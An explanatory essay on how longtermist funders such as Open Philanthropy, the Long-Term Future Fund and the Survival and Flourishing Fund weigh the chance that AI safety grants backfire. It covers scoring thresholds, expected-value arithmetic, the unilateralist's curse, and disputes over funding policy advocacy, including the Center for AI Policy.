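# How longtermist grantmakers weigh the risk that AI safety grants do harm

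## The funders and how a possible harm enters their decisions

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the most important things people can do now, largely because so many people may live later. Donors who hold this view have put much of their money into reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They fund technical safety research, policy work, and training for people who want to enter the field. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most useful ways to give.

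Longtermist grantmakers turn down most projects because they expect little from them. Occasionally they turn one down because they think it could leave the world worse off, a possibility known as downside risk. How often that happens, and how much weight they give this risk, depends on who controls the money and how they vote on grants.

### Three funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. It advises donors on which grants to make, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 paper by Open Philanthropy grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser, lists 37 grants that the organisation made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for AI governance, including a 2017 grant to OpenAI. Muehlhauser uses "AI governance" to mean the norms, laws and institutions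 that shape how AI turns out. Open Philanthropy also paid for much of what smaller funders did.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. Its managers worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that passed a first screening. About 45% of its funding in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so the two funders were not fully independent. The managers closed the fund in 2026, mainly to do other work, and split the remaining balance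 between a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave out $9.6 million in one round in 2021. Other programmes have since adopted its method of allocating money, the S-process, which had been used to award more than $100 million in grants by 2026. One of them, Lightcone Commons, planned to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

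### How a grant gets approved

Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described the Long-Term Future Fund's procedure in August 2023, in a post that also asked readers for donations. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 was 2.9 because money had become scarce. Managers scored carefully mainly when an application was near the threshold, and did not try to estimate the exact value of projects that would clearly pass or fail.

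Zero on this scale meant no impact, and managers could use the lower half for projects they expected to do harm. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained in a public question-and-answer session that, because scores were averaged, "an excited minority" could secure a grant that most of the committee would not have approved. With four managers and a threshold of 2.5, for example, one score of +5 and three of +2 average 2.75, so the project is funded even though three of the four managers scored it below the threshold.

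With the same four managers, a single score of -5 was enough to block a project even if everyone else gave +5, because the average would be 2.5, which did not pass. A manager convinced of a serious harm therefore had more influence on the result than an enthusiastic one, at least on paper. In the fund's early years, any member could also veto a recommendation outright.

Managers seem to have used this power sparingly. In the 2020 session, a Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed that caution about significant harm affected fewer than 10% of the fund's decisions, with a higher share in policy, biosecurity and community building. No count was published to support the figure. It is consistent with Zhang's 2023 answer to a question about which kinds of grants were most controversial among fund managers. Zhang listed first the grants with both a high upside and a high downside, and wrote that managers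 often disagreed about how to weigh the two. According to another reply, disputes were more common where the path to impact was indirect, as in governance work, outreach or forecasting.

In one example from the report by Bergal and colleagues, Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked for $72,827 to run a two-day workshop in Japan. The workshop would bring together senior Japanese AI researchers and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Parikh liked the idea, but had doubts about the company's leadership and was unsure whether the event would give the company undue influence. Parikh also suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway and would spend the freed money on something less valuable. Together these doubts cut Parikh's estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter of what it would have been without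 them. The fund still approved the grant, treating the possible harm as something that lowered its value but that a strong enough case could outweigh.

The public write-ups probably understate such doubts. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its explanation. The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, then ran its own checks, but these concerned charitable purposes and logistics.

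Open Philanthropy had no comparable public score. Its published criteria for AI governance grants include the project's theory of change, the applicant's track record and strategic judgment, the budget, and whether the applicant knows what could go wrong and can prioritize the risks. Staff weigh these "holistically", with no fixed weights. The risk criterion covers the applicant's attitude but not how likely or severe a harm would be. LTFF managers took a similar view. In the 2020 session, one adviser encouraged people to try risky projects if they took criticism seriously and checked their plans with others in the field. The adviser expected the fund to reject applicants who took risks without these precautions.

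Open Philanthropy's staff also answered to a small group. A participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's session summarised Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb as 50/40/10. Half of a grantmaker's grants needed clear support from Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders. Another 40% could go to projects that the two could imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10% was at the grantmaker's discretion. If the summary is right, a worry that either of them had could affect most of the portfolio.

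SFF comes closest to letting each evaluator act alone. Its recommenders enter into software how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, how much money the applicant could use, and how quickly the value falls in between. The software then cycles through the recommenders, assigning $1,000 at each turn to whatever that recommender values most, until the money runs out. Recommenders argue in meetings about whether a project could backfire, but one who fears harm can withhold only their own share, and a colleague who disagrees can still fund the project. Funders influence the result by deciding how much money to route through each recommender.

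### Two meanings of "risky"

All these funders say they are willing to take risks, which can mean two things. EA Funds, the platform that hosted the LTFF, distinguished for its donors between the risk that a grant has little or no impact and the risk that it is "net-negative", meaning significantly harmful all things considered. When EA Funds labelled a fund high-risk, it meant only the first. Fund managers were supposed to avoid grants that risked significant harm, whatever the fund's label. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* adds that a grant can achieve its aim and still do more harm than good through its side effects, and that the fund should probably not make such a grant.

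The Long-Term Future Fund drew the same line in 2023. With more donations, it would lower its threshold and fund weaker projects, but it would never fund a project that it believed to be "net harmful in expectation". It could still fund a project that had some chance of going badly wrong, provided that the benefits outweighed the harms on average.

Three kinds of harm come up most often in arguments about AI safety grants:

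- **Backfiring advocacy.** A clumsy approach to policymakers can make them less willing to listen later, or lead them to a bad decision that is hard to reverse.
- **Capabilities spillover.** Work that a donor pays for in the name of safety can also make AI more powerful, and so bring dangerous systems closer.
- **Reputational damage.** A project can attract bad press or give people a poor first impression of everyone who works on the problem.

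The LTFF named versions of all three in 2020, along with some less obvious harms. A weak team might occupy a coordinating role that a better team would have filled a year later. A badly run outreach programme for high-school students might make parents refuse the next one. The fund's managers thought that most projects carried no such danger, and that a much bigger constraint was the shortage of projects with any real chance of success.

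### What a chance of harm does to the value of a grant

Funders compare risky grants by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. EA Funds gives the example of two bets, a 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average, so a funder that makes many such bets has no reason to prefer the safer one.

In hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most of its grants will fail, because a few large successes can make up for the failures. Muehlhauser's model of a hit is a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for in 1991. Its report helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to create a programme that had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. One success of that size could justify funding a great many reports that are forgotten.

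A chance of harm lowers a grant's expected value, as Open Philanthropy showed with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. The second has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 40% chance of producing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 minus 20, or 20 units, which is one unit for every $50,000. A funder that wants at least one unit of benefit for every $40,000 would make the first grant and refuse the second, even though the second is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

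In general, if a grant has probability *p* of a benefit *B* and probability *q* of a harm *H*, then

expected value = (*p* × *B*) − (*q* × *H*)

and the cost per unit is the size of the grant divided by that figure. An outcome of "nothing" drops out of the formula however likely it is, while every point of probability on the harmful outcome subtracts something. In Muehlhauser's example, a 20% chance of harm costs exactly as much as halving the chance of success from 40% to 20%. If the harm were twice as large as the benefit, the grant would be worth nothing at all. The result is only as good as the guesses for *q* and *H*, and those are usually the hardest numbers to estimate.

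Possible harm to other people makes grantmaking unlike business investment, though funders like to compare the two. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which shares managers with the LTFF, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it resembles a hedge fund or a venture capital firm more than a typical philanthropy. But an investor in a failed company loses at most the money invested, even if the company did great damage to other people. A philanthropist who cares about those people has to count the damage in full, and it can be many times the size of the grant.

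Muehlhauser's main concern was a special case he called sign uncertainty, in which the funder doesn't know whether a project's success would be good or bad on balance. Stricter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might ease political conflict through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. In such cases, the funder may regret a grant even if the grantee does everything it promised.

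The example shows why this is worse than ordinary doubt about whether a plan will work. The second grant has a 60% chance of a large effect, with two-to-one odds that any such effect is good. If a brilliant team raised the chance of an effect to 100% and the odds stayed the same, the grant would be worth about 33 units. That is still less than the 40 units of the first grant, even though the first grant fails more often than not. If the odds were even, the second grant would be worth nothing however skilled the team, and if they were worse than even, a more capable team would do more damage.

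Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty (doubt about whether a grant would do more good than harm) more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical alignment research. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research into which goals would help, along with training and career support for people who might work on them later. It also funded advocacy for a few goals it had come to think were good, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are reliable. In 2020 its views were still changing too quickly for it to have a settled list of such goals.

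All of this arithmetic may be reduced to a single score for each application. In the summer of 2023, an LTFF score of 2 meant rejection. That score could describe a harmless project of modest value, or a very promising one that a manager had marked down because it might do harm.

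## The case for caution and the case for taking more risk

Longtermists often compare their grants to investments in startups, where a few large successes can make up for many failures. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in *How x-risk projects are different from startups* (2019) that this comparison leaves out harm. Unlike a failed startup, a project meant to reduce existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than its budget. Kulveit called projects that do this much harm "anti-unicorns", in contrast to the "unicorns" that investors look for, which are startups worth more than a billion dollars.

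Kulveit thought the most harmful projects could be ones in which a competent team does what it promised and changes the world, but in a way that is wrong for reasons few people noticed. In one of Kulveit's hypothetical examples, a group persuades a major international regulator to create an AI safety certificate before the basic research exists, and the certificate gives everyone a false sense of security.

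The post gave no real examples. When a reader asked for some, Kulveit claimed to be able to list about ten projects or actions with large downsides, but expected that naming them would cause controversy. Another commenter, Jonas Vollmer, suggested Intentional Insights, an outreach group whose conduct effective altruists had criticised at length. The reader replied that it had done almost no damage. Vollmer answered that dealing with it had probably taken several weeks of senior people's time. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the harm an anti-unicorn would do. Kulveit's argument therefore depends more on possible harm than on past harm. Kulveit also asked readers not to take it as advice against funding projects, and thought that a cruder version of the same warning had already stopped some good ones.

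### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful projects can get funded even if every funder is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which several parties can each act alone. Each party acts if it estimates that the action would do good overall. Some of the estimates will be too high, and a single overestimate can be enough for a harmful action to go ahead. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

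Suppose that five funders independently consider a harmful project, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that the project gets funded. The risk is this high even though none of the funders is careless, because one mistaken approval is enough to fund the project.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues used, each party's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If each party has probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* parties goes ahead is

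1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single party would go ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four parties would go ahead about half the time. Mildly harmful actions go ahead much more often than terrible ones in this model, because few people misjudge a terrible action by enough to think it good. This is somewhat reassuring, unless the worst projects are also the hardest to recognise, as Kulveit feared.

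Bostrom and colleagues suggested that the parties share what they know, hold a vote, or each require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting alone. They calculated the required estimate for a case in which actions are as likely to be good as bad. If only one party can act, it should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1, which is as large as the typical error.

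The 41% figure assumes that funders make mistakes independently, but real funders don't, because they talk to each other and some share money, as Open Philanthropy and the LTFF did. If all five funders always made the same mistake, the harmful project would be funded only 10% of the time. The true figure for a group of similar funders is probably between 10% and 41%.

### Projects that other funders have turned down

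Applicants usually approach funders one after another, and a later funder may not know about the earlier refusals. The projects still looking for money then include many that better-informed funders have rejected, a problem known as adverse selection. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes the problem from inside the LTFF. Zhang had a reason to want donors to consult the fund or give through it, having evaluated grants for the LTFF, which was seeking donations that month.

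Three of Zhang's anonymised rejections involved possible harm. One application had plenty of buzzwords and some endorsements, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. In another case, another funder told Zhang about serious problems with a project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could do serious harm. In the third, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and found enough reason to doubt the applicant's integrity to reject the application. Zhang's examples of reasons for such doubt included credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

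Several other projects on the list were rejected over ordinary quality concerns, such as mediocre results from an earlier grant. Zhang chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm, and wrote that most rejected projects didn't seem worth the money. Zhang also changed details and merged some cases to protect the applicants, so outsiders can't check whether the decisions were right.

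The LTFF had several reasons not to publish explanations like these. Some of the information was private, and writing explanations took time. If a funder publicly attacked an individual applicant, it could look like bullying. Other funders might copy the LTFF's judgment instead of forming their own, and promising people might not apply if they risked public criticism.

This silence misled some donors. Several told another LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would do so, and they could pay sooner. The manager looked into the grants and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects. The manager also doubted that the LTFF would have funded some of the others.

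A rejection is hard to interpret even for a donor who hears about it. Zhang pointed out that the first funder might have had good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that had nothing to do with the new donor's aims. For example, after the LTFF raised its threshold, it refused some projects only because it was short of money. A donor with money to spare could sensibly fund those but not projects the LTFF had refused over faked data, and the two kinds of refusal looked the same from outside.

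As a remedy, Zhang proposed that longtermist funders talk to each other by default, and the LTFF was working on a more systematic way to do this. One commenter objected that private warnings could spread a single person's judgment through the whole field without the applicant ever hearing it. Zhang agreed in part, and thought funders should share their conclusions about an applicant's character and what they had learned from experts whom the next funder was unlikely to consult. Zhang also thought they should not share the mere fact that a proposal fell below their threshold, or their opinion of public work that others could read for themselves.

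### The bureaucrat's curse

Sharing warnings can go too far if one funder's objection is enough to stop a project everywhere. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, called this the bureaucrat's curse, because when everyone has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides. He agreed that a project meant to do good can do almost unlimited harm, but in his experience the movement was generally too cautious. If one person objected strongly to a plan, going ahead felt irresponsible even when it was the right thing to do. Some people even treated the unilateralist's curse as a reason for organisations not to compete with each other.

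By the same arithmetic as before, if a good project needs the consent of five funders and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues had already pointed out that vetoes create the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". The table shows what happens under three rules if five funders each independently misjudge a project 10% of the time.

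| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can pay for it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one funder can block it | 0.001% | 41% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A majority vote does well on both counts, which is why MacAskill recommended following the median view instead of the most optimistic or pessimistic one. But all five funders would have to study every project and accept the result, and a vote corrects only mistakes they don't share.

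Zhang thought that too much caution can have significant downsides or even do harm on balance, and gave an example. An application looked promising, but a few things in the applicant's history were worrying. Before Zhang could finish looking into them, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Zhang could learn this only because the other funder had taken the risk. If the LTFF had been the only funder, the project would probably have been delayed or abandoned, and Zhang's caution would have seemed justified.

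MacAskill thought that people rarely notice losses of this kind. Critics blame organisations for what they do badly, but almost nobody gets blamed for not starting a useful one. To show what a cautious funder might miss, he imagined 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, and one leads to a way of spending $100 million that is 20% better than the alternatives. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. The example assumes that none of the failures does harm, and a single failure that did $10 million worth of damage would cancel the net gain.

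Later events undermined MacAskill's real example of a huge success. Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge to give away part of their income, had about 7,000 members in 2022. One of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with an estimated fortune of $24 billion. MacAskill calculated that even if no other member gave anything, the average pledge was worth about $2 million, roughly 30 times an earlier estimate that some people had thought too optimistic. FTX collapsed six months later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. A few large successes may still outweigh everything else, but even the movement's leaders had wrongly judged that their largest apparent success did more good than harm.

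A broader argument for risk comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general rule of caution would mostly slow progress, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that history might favour people who act alone, but suspected that the successes are easier to remember than the failures. They also thought that the balance differs between fields, and that the pressure to conform may now be weak in science. Kulveit and MacAskill disagreed about whether that pressure is weak among AI safety funders.

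### When it pays to screen out harmful projects

Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, thought Zhang's problem was real but not worth much effort to solve. Chen had a stake in the answer because Manifund gives budgets to individuals who each choose their own grants, as *announcing manifund regrants* (2023) explains. It had checked with other funders on only about two of its first 20 grants. In the comments on Zhang's post, Chen compared longtermist grants to very early startup investments, where the important thing is not to miss the next Facebook. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected, as Kulveit had, that a bad grant can do far more harm than wasting the money spent on it.

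Chen replied that this depends on how good the best projects are and how bad the worst ones are, and gave two imaginary sets of 100 projects:

- In the first, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 do roughly nothing. The total is +600.
- In the second, two projects are worth +1000 each, three are worth −1000 each, and the other 95 do roughly nothing. The total is −1000.

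Chen thought that funding everything would work well in the first case, and that careful filtering would matter a lot in the second. Chen didn't calculate how good the filter would have to be, but the numbers make this easy to do. A screen is worth having if

share of harm removed × total harm > share of benefit lost × total benefit

Suppose a screen stops three of the four harmful projects in the first set, preventing 300 units of harm. It may also reject the one great success, which is worth 1000 units, so the screen is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 30%. The chance could easily be higher if the process turns away unusual people or takes six months to give an answer.

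Now suppose a screen catches two of the three harmful projects in the second set. It prevents 2000 units of harm, as much as the two successes are worth together, so it improves the total unless it also rejects both successes. But the funder would also improve the total by funding nothing. To do better than that, the screen has to keep more than half of the benefit.

Chen guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often look unpromising at first. Chen's own company, the prediction market Manifold, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for its first grant, and the startup programme Y Combinator had turned it down. If Chen is right, screening will reject many projects that would have succeeded. Kulveit argued, by contrast, that the worst projects may look excellent because capable people run them. If so, funders who check only the quality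 of the team will miss the harms that matter most, and they have to examine the plan itself.

Nobody has measured which of the two sets is closer to reality. Chen called the view an intuition, and Kulveit's examples were hypothetical. In a 2025 discussion of *Announcing Manival*, which describes a tool that uses AI to evaluate grants, Chen still believed, though not very confidently, that the losses from adverse selection were "pretty negligible" compared with the gains from growing the field.

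### More donors, and perhaps more deciders

The number of possible funders is growing. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees may also become large donors, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. It is unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety. Canelakes (2026) adds in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges are not binding and that their value depends on the share price.

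Adding independent funders makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, at least one will fund it 41% of the time when there are five funders and 65% of the time when there are ten. More funders also give a good project more chances, but how much this helps depends on how often each funder misses good projects. If each misses them only 10% of the time, five funders are enough to ensure that a good project is almost always funded. If a good project looks so odd that each funder has an 80% chance of refusing it, it goes unfunded 33% of the time with five funders and 11% with ten. The growth in the number of funders is therefore good news if Chen is right that the best projects look unpromising, and more worrying if most good projects are easy to recognise.

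Some new donors, though, add money without adding another independent judgment. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient Giving now runs funds that individual donors can join. When a donor joins one, the chance of a mistake stays the same while the amount at stake goes up. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, urges donors to avoid such pooling and to back risky projects themselves. The post accepts that the largest funders have reason to be careful, because one bad grant can damage the rest of their portfolio, but argues that small donors with separate reputations can take more risk. That is true of the risk to a donor's reputation, but a project that sets back AI policy or speeds up dangerous research does the same harm whoever funds it.

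## Whether policy advocacy backfires often enough to need a higher bar

Some people who lobby for AI safety laws complain that funders apply a stricter standard to them than to researchers. Sam Hilton, posting as weeatquince, made this complaint about the LTFF in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (August 2022). Hilton had a personal interest, since the fund's only published grant for policy advocacy had gone to Hilton's work with a group of UK legislators in 2019. Hilton knew of five other applicants who seemed competent but got nothing. Some applicants said they were told that their plans carried high risks, which the fund could not specify, or that an unnamed person had vetoed the plans.

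Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund, confirmed most of this and defended it. Bergal set a "much higher" bar for projects that deal with policymakers than for policy research. The fund regularly paid for research on AI governance, but Bergal could think of only three grants in the previous year that involved contact with policymakers. The bar was also higher for organisations than for other projects, because an organisation may carry on after the fund has decided it isn't worth supporting.

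### Four ways a policy project could do harm

Bergal listed four possible harms. Ian David Moss, who had some knowledge of how at least three effective altruist funders made decisions, answered all four the next day.

Moss replied to the concern that a project could push for a harmful policy by saying that a bad proposal has little chance of becoming law, because lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and legislators all compete to influence policy. But this competition also stops good proposals. If it cut every proposal's chances to a tenth, the expected benefit and the expected harm would both fall to a tenth, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Moss's argument works only if the process stops bad ideas more often than good ones. Moss thought it might, because people with other interests would test each idea.

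A project could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Moss thought election campaigns were more likely to do this than ordinary policy work, and pointed to Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress as a test. Flynn ran on effective altruist themes with support from two of the largest Democratic donors, and Moss saw no sign that the campaign had made longtermism partisan. The test was mild because Flynn lost the Democratic primary and never faced a Republican.

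Bergal agreed that both harms were very unlikely for most grants, but added that they were more likely when a project was unusually good at getting its policies adopted. A funder therefore can't avoid them just by choosing capable people. Kulveit had the same worry about competent teams with mistaken plans.

Bergal conceded less on the other two. Advocates could make people who care about the long-term future look unrealistic or incompetent to policymakers. Moss thought that such advocates would fail and so do little damage, and that press coverage and the support of several billionaires would shape opinion far more. Bergal answered that people who want to meet policymakers often can, and that policymakers form an impression of them whether or not the proposal makes progress. This seems right, since one bad meeting is enough to leave a bad impression. The billionaires' support also proved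 unreliable, as Bankman-Fried's company collapsed three months later.

Finally, a project could end up "taking up the space", so that later advocates have to work through it. Moss replied that policymakers already hear from so many groups that one more makes little difference. Bergal was more worried about the other advocates, who might assume someone was already doing the job or feel awkward about competing. Bergal had seen this happen to other effective altruist projects, but didn't say which ones.

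### Small benefits make small risks matter

Bergal's main reason for the rejections, at least the ones Bergal could remember, was that the projects didn't seem to have a large upside. The risk of harm mattered less. Many of the projects were about AI policy, and Bergal thought the field had few good, concrete requests to make of policymakers.

A small risk of harm can make a project not worth funding if its expected benefit is also small. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing 50 units of harm, which is an expected loss of 1 unit. If its expected benefit is only 0.8 units, it isn't worth doing even if it costs nothing. If its expected benefit is 20 units, the same risk reduces its value by only 5%. Bergal could therefore reject most advocacy without believing that it often backfires.

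Hilton replied that there were plenty of good proposals and pointed to a database of more than 250 policy ideas for reducing existential risk. None of the rejected applications that Hilton knew about had focused on AI. But Hilton thought that AI policy work in the UK was very unlikely to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the two had fairly similar views on AI.

Moss also thought that funders rarely considered the risk of doing nothing, since someone with worse ideas may get a policymaker's attention if an advocate doesn't. Bergal would have liked to estimate the risks of every application, but the fund lacked the time and focused on projects with an unusually high upside. Moss accepted this but objected to using "an extreme version of the precautionary principle" in place of an estimate.

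Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy broadly agreed with Bergal. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that most things that touch policy "have a high chance of being negative". He applied this to alignment research too, because its results influence what policymakers do. If he is right, funding research instead of advocacy avoids less of the risk than funders might think.

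### Asking outside experts

For borderline policy grants, Bergal relied heavily on advice from people who already worked in policy, because they knew more than the fund's managers and a badly run project could damage their own work. But they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so funding decisions depended a lot on whom Bergal asked.

Hilton worried that if several experts each had a veto, they might together block almost everything, each for a different reason. The bureaucrat's curse is the same problem among funders.

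Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, answered that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts and usually made a grant if one manager was excited about it. That rules out the worst case, in which many experts can each veto a grant. But Habryka also said that in policy and biosecurity the fund probably wouldn't make a grant if the expert it asked had a negative view of it, and that it might be consulting more experts on policy grants than on others. If one objection were enough to block a project, and each expert independently objected to 40% of good projects, even two experts would block 64% of them.

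Advisers also have mixed incentives. Someone who already lobbies on AI has good reason to worry about a clumsy newcomer, but may also prefer not to share donors and contacts with a competent one. Neither Bergal nor Habryka said how the fund told these motives apart.

### The Center for AI Policy

The best-documented rejection of an advocacy group came three years later. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. It wanted a law that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block unsafe ones. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Its first funders were the Lightspeed Grants programme and private donors, according to its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. SFF also supported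 it.

In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations that described what CAIP had done in just under two years:

- It held 406 meetings with congressional offices.
- It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted CAIP in their press releases.
- Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power.

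CAIP did this with about six full-time staff on average, and by 2025 it needed about $1.6 million a year. None of the bills it edited became law. Green-Lowe said that naming the offices that had accepted the edits would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. When a reader called CAIP's results hard to verify, Green-Lowe replied that no donor had ever raised this concern, and that CAIP would gladly have taken donors along to meetings.

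In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eight funders and individual donors that CAIP had approached without success, and later published some of their replies.

Open Philanthropy thought highly of CAIP's work on policy ideas, but said in an email that CAIP did not meet an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It explained that money for such groups was scarce because of "heightened sensitivities" and less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was not strong enough. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that Longview's donors could not fund all the promising opportunities they had in AI policy.

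The LTFF had sent only a standard rejection in March 2024. One of its managers, who had worked at CAIP until the month before, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy in general seemed unpromising. Another worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity, and that it might give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three articles in which CAIP had written openly about the risk of extinction.

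None of the replies that Green-Lowe published contains a claim that CAIP would do harm, though that second manager came closest to making one. Doubts about "political aptitudes" might be a polite way to make that claim, since Bergal feared clumsy lobbyists. Funders also have reasons to keep such criticism private, and one commenter on the appeal suspected that they knew something they weren't saying. Green-Lowe replied that if a funder had named people whom CAIP had offended, or groups it had crowded out, CAIP would probably have accepted the decision.

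Funders said that they expected modest results and that money for lobbying was short. Those reasons are enough to explain the rejections without any fear of backfire. Open Philanthropy did not object to lobbying groups in general. It had made large grants to another one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, including for its 501(c)(4) work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*.

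Readers of the appeal offered two other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, thought that press stories tying advocacy groups to their donors might have made funders wary. Another suspected, but wasn't confident, that funders with financial ties to AI companies would avoid groups that might slow those companies down. That reader noted as a counterexample that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP.

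### Would a scoring system help?

Green-Lowe blamed the way funders make decisions. By Green-Lowe's count, funders' AI safety teams had about four people with research backgrounds for every one with political advocacy experience. Green-Lowe argued that, without written standards, these teams favoured the kind of work they knew. A commenter on Hilton's post had raised a similar concern in 2022, when the LTFF's website listed four managers with computer science degrees and none with policy experience. Bergal replied that the list was out of date and that the fund had recently added a manager. According to the commenter, the new manager had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and political campaigns. Linch Zhang doubted that people with policy backgrounds would be more optimistic about policy grants.

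Green-Lowe, who had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties, wanted AI safety funders to publish a rubric listing their criteria and the points available for each. A housing programme in those competitions could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Under Green-Lowe's proposal, AI safety funders could still overrule the total, but they would have to explain why in writing.

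One grantmaker objected, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. A lobbying group that earned points for meetings could hold hundreds of pointless ones. In response, Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well, and letting funders use their judgment when the total looked wrong.

Another objection was that nobody knows how to estimate the benefits. The LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevented, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe thought that even a guess correct to the nearest factor of ten would be better than none.

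The grantmakers have the stronger case on measurement. A homelessness programme can count the people it houses within a year, but Green-Lowe accepted that AI governance work produces little feedback of this kind. Awarding points for activity would also not show whether the work backfired, because CAIP would still have counted 406 meetings if it had annoyed half of the staff it met.

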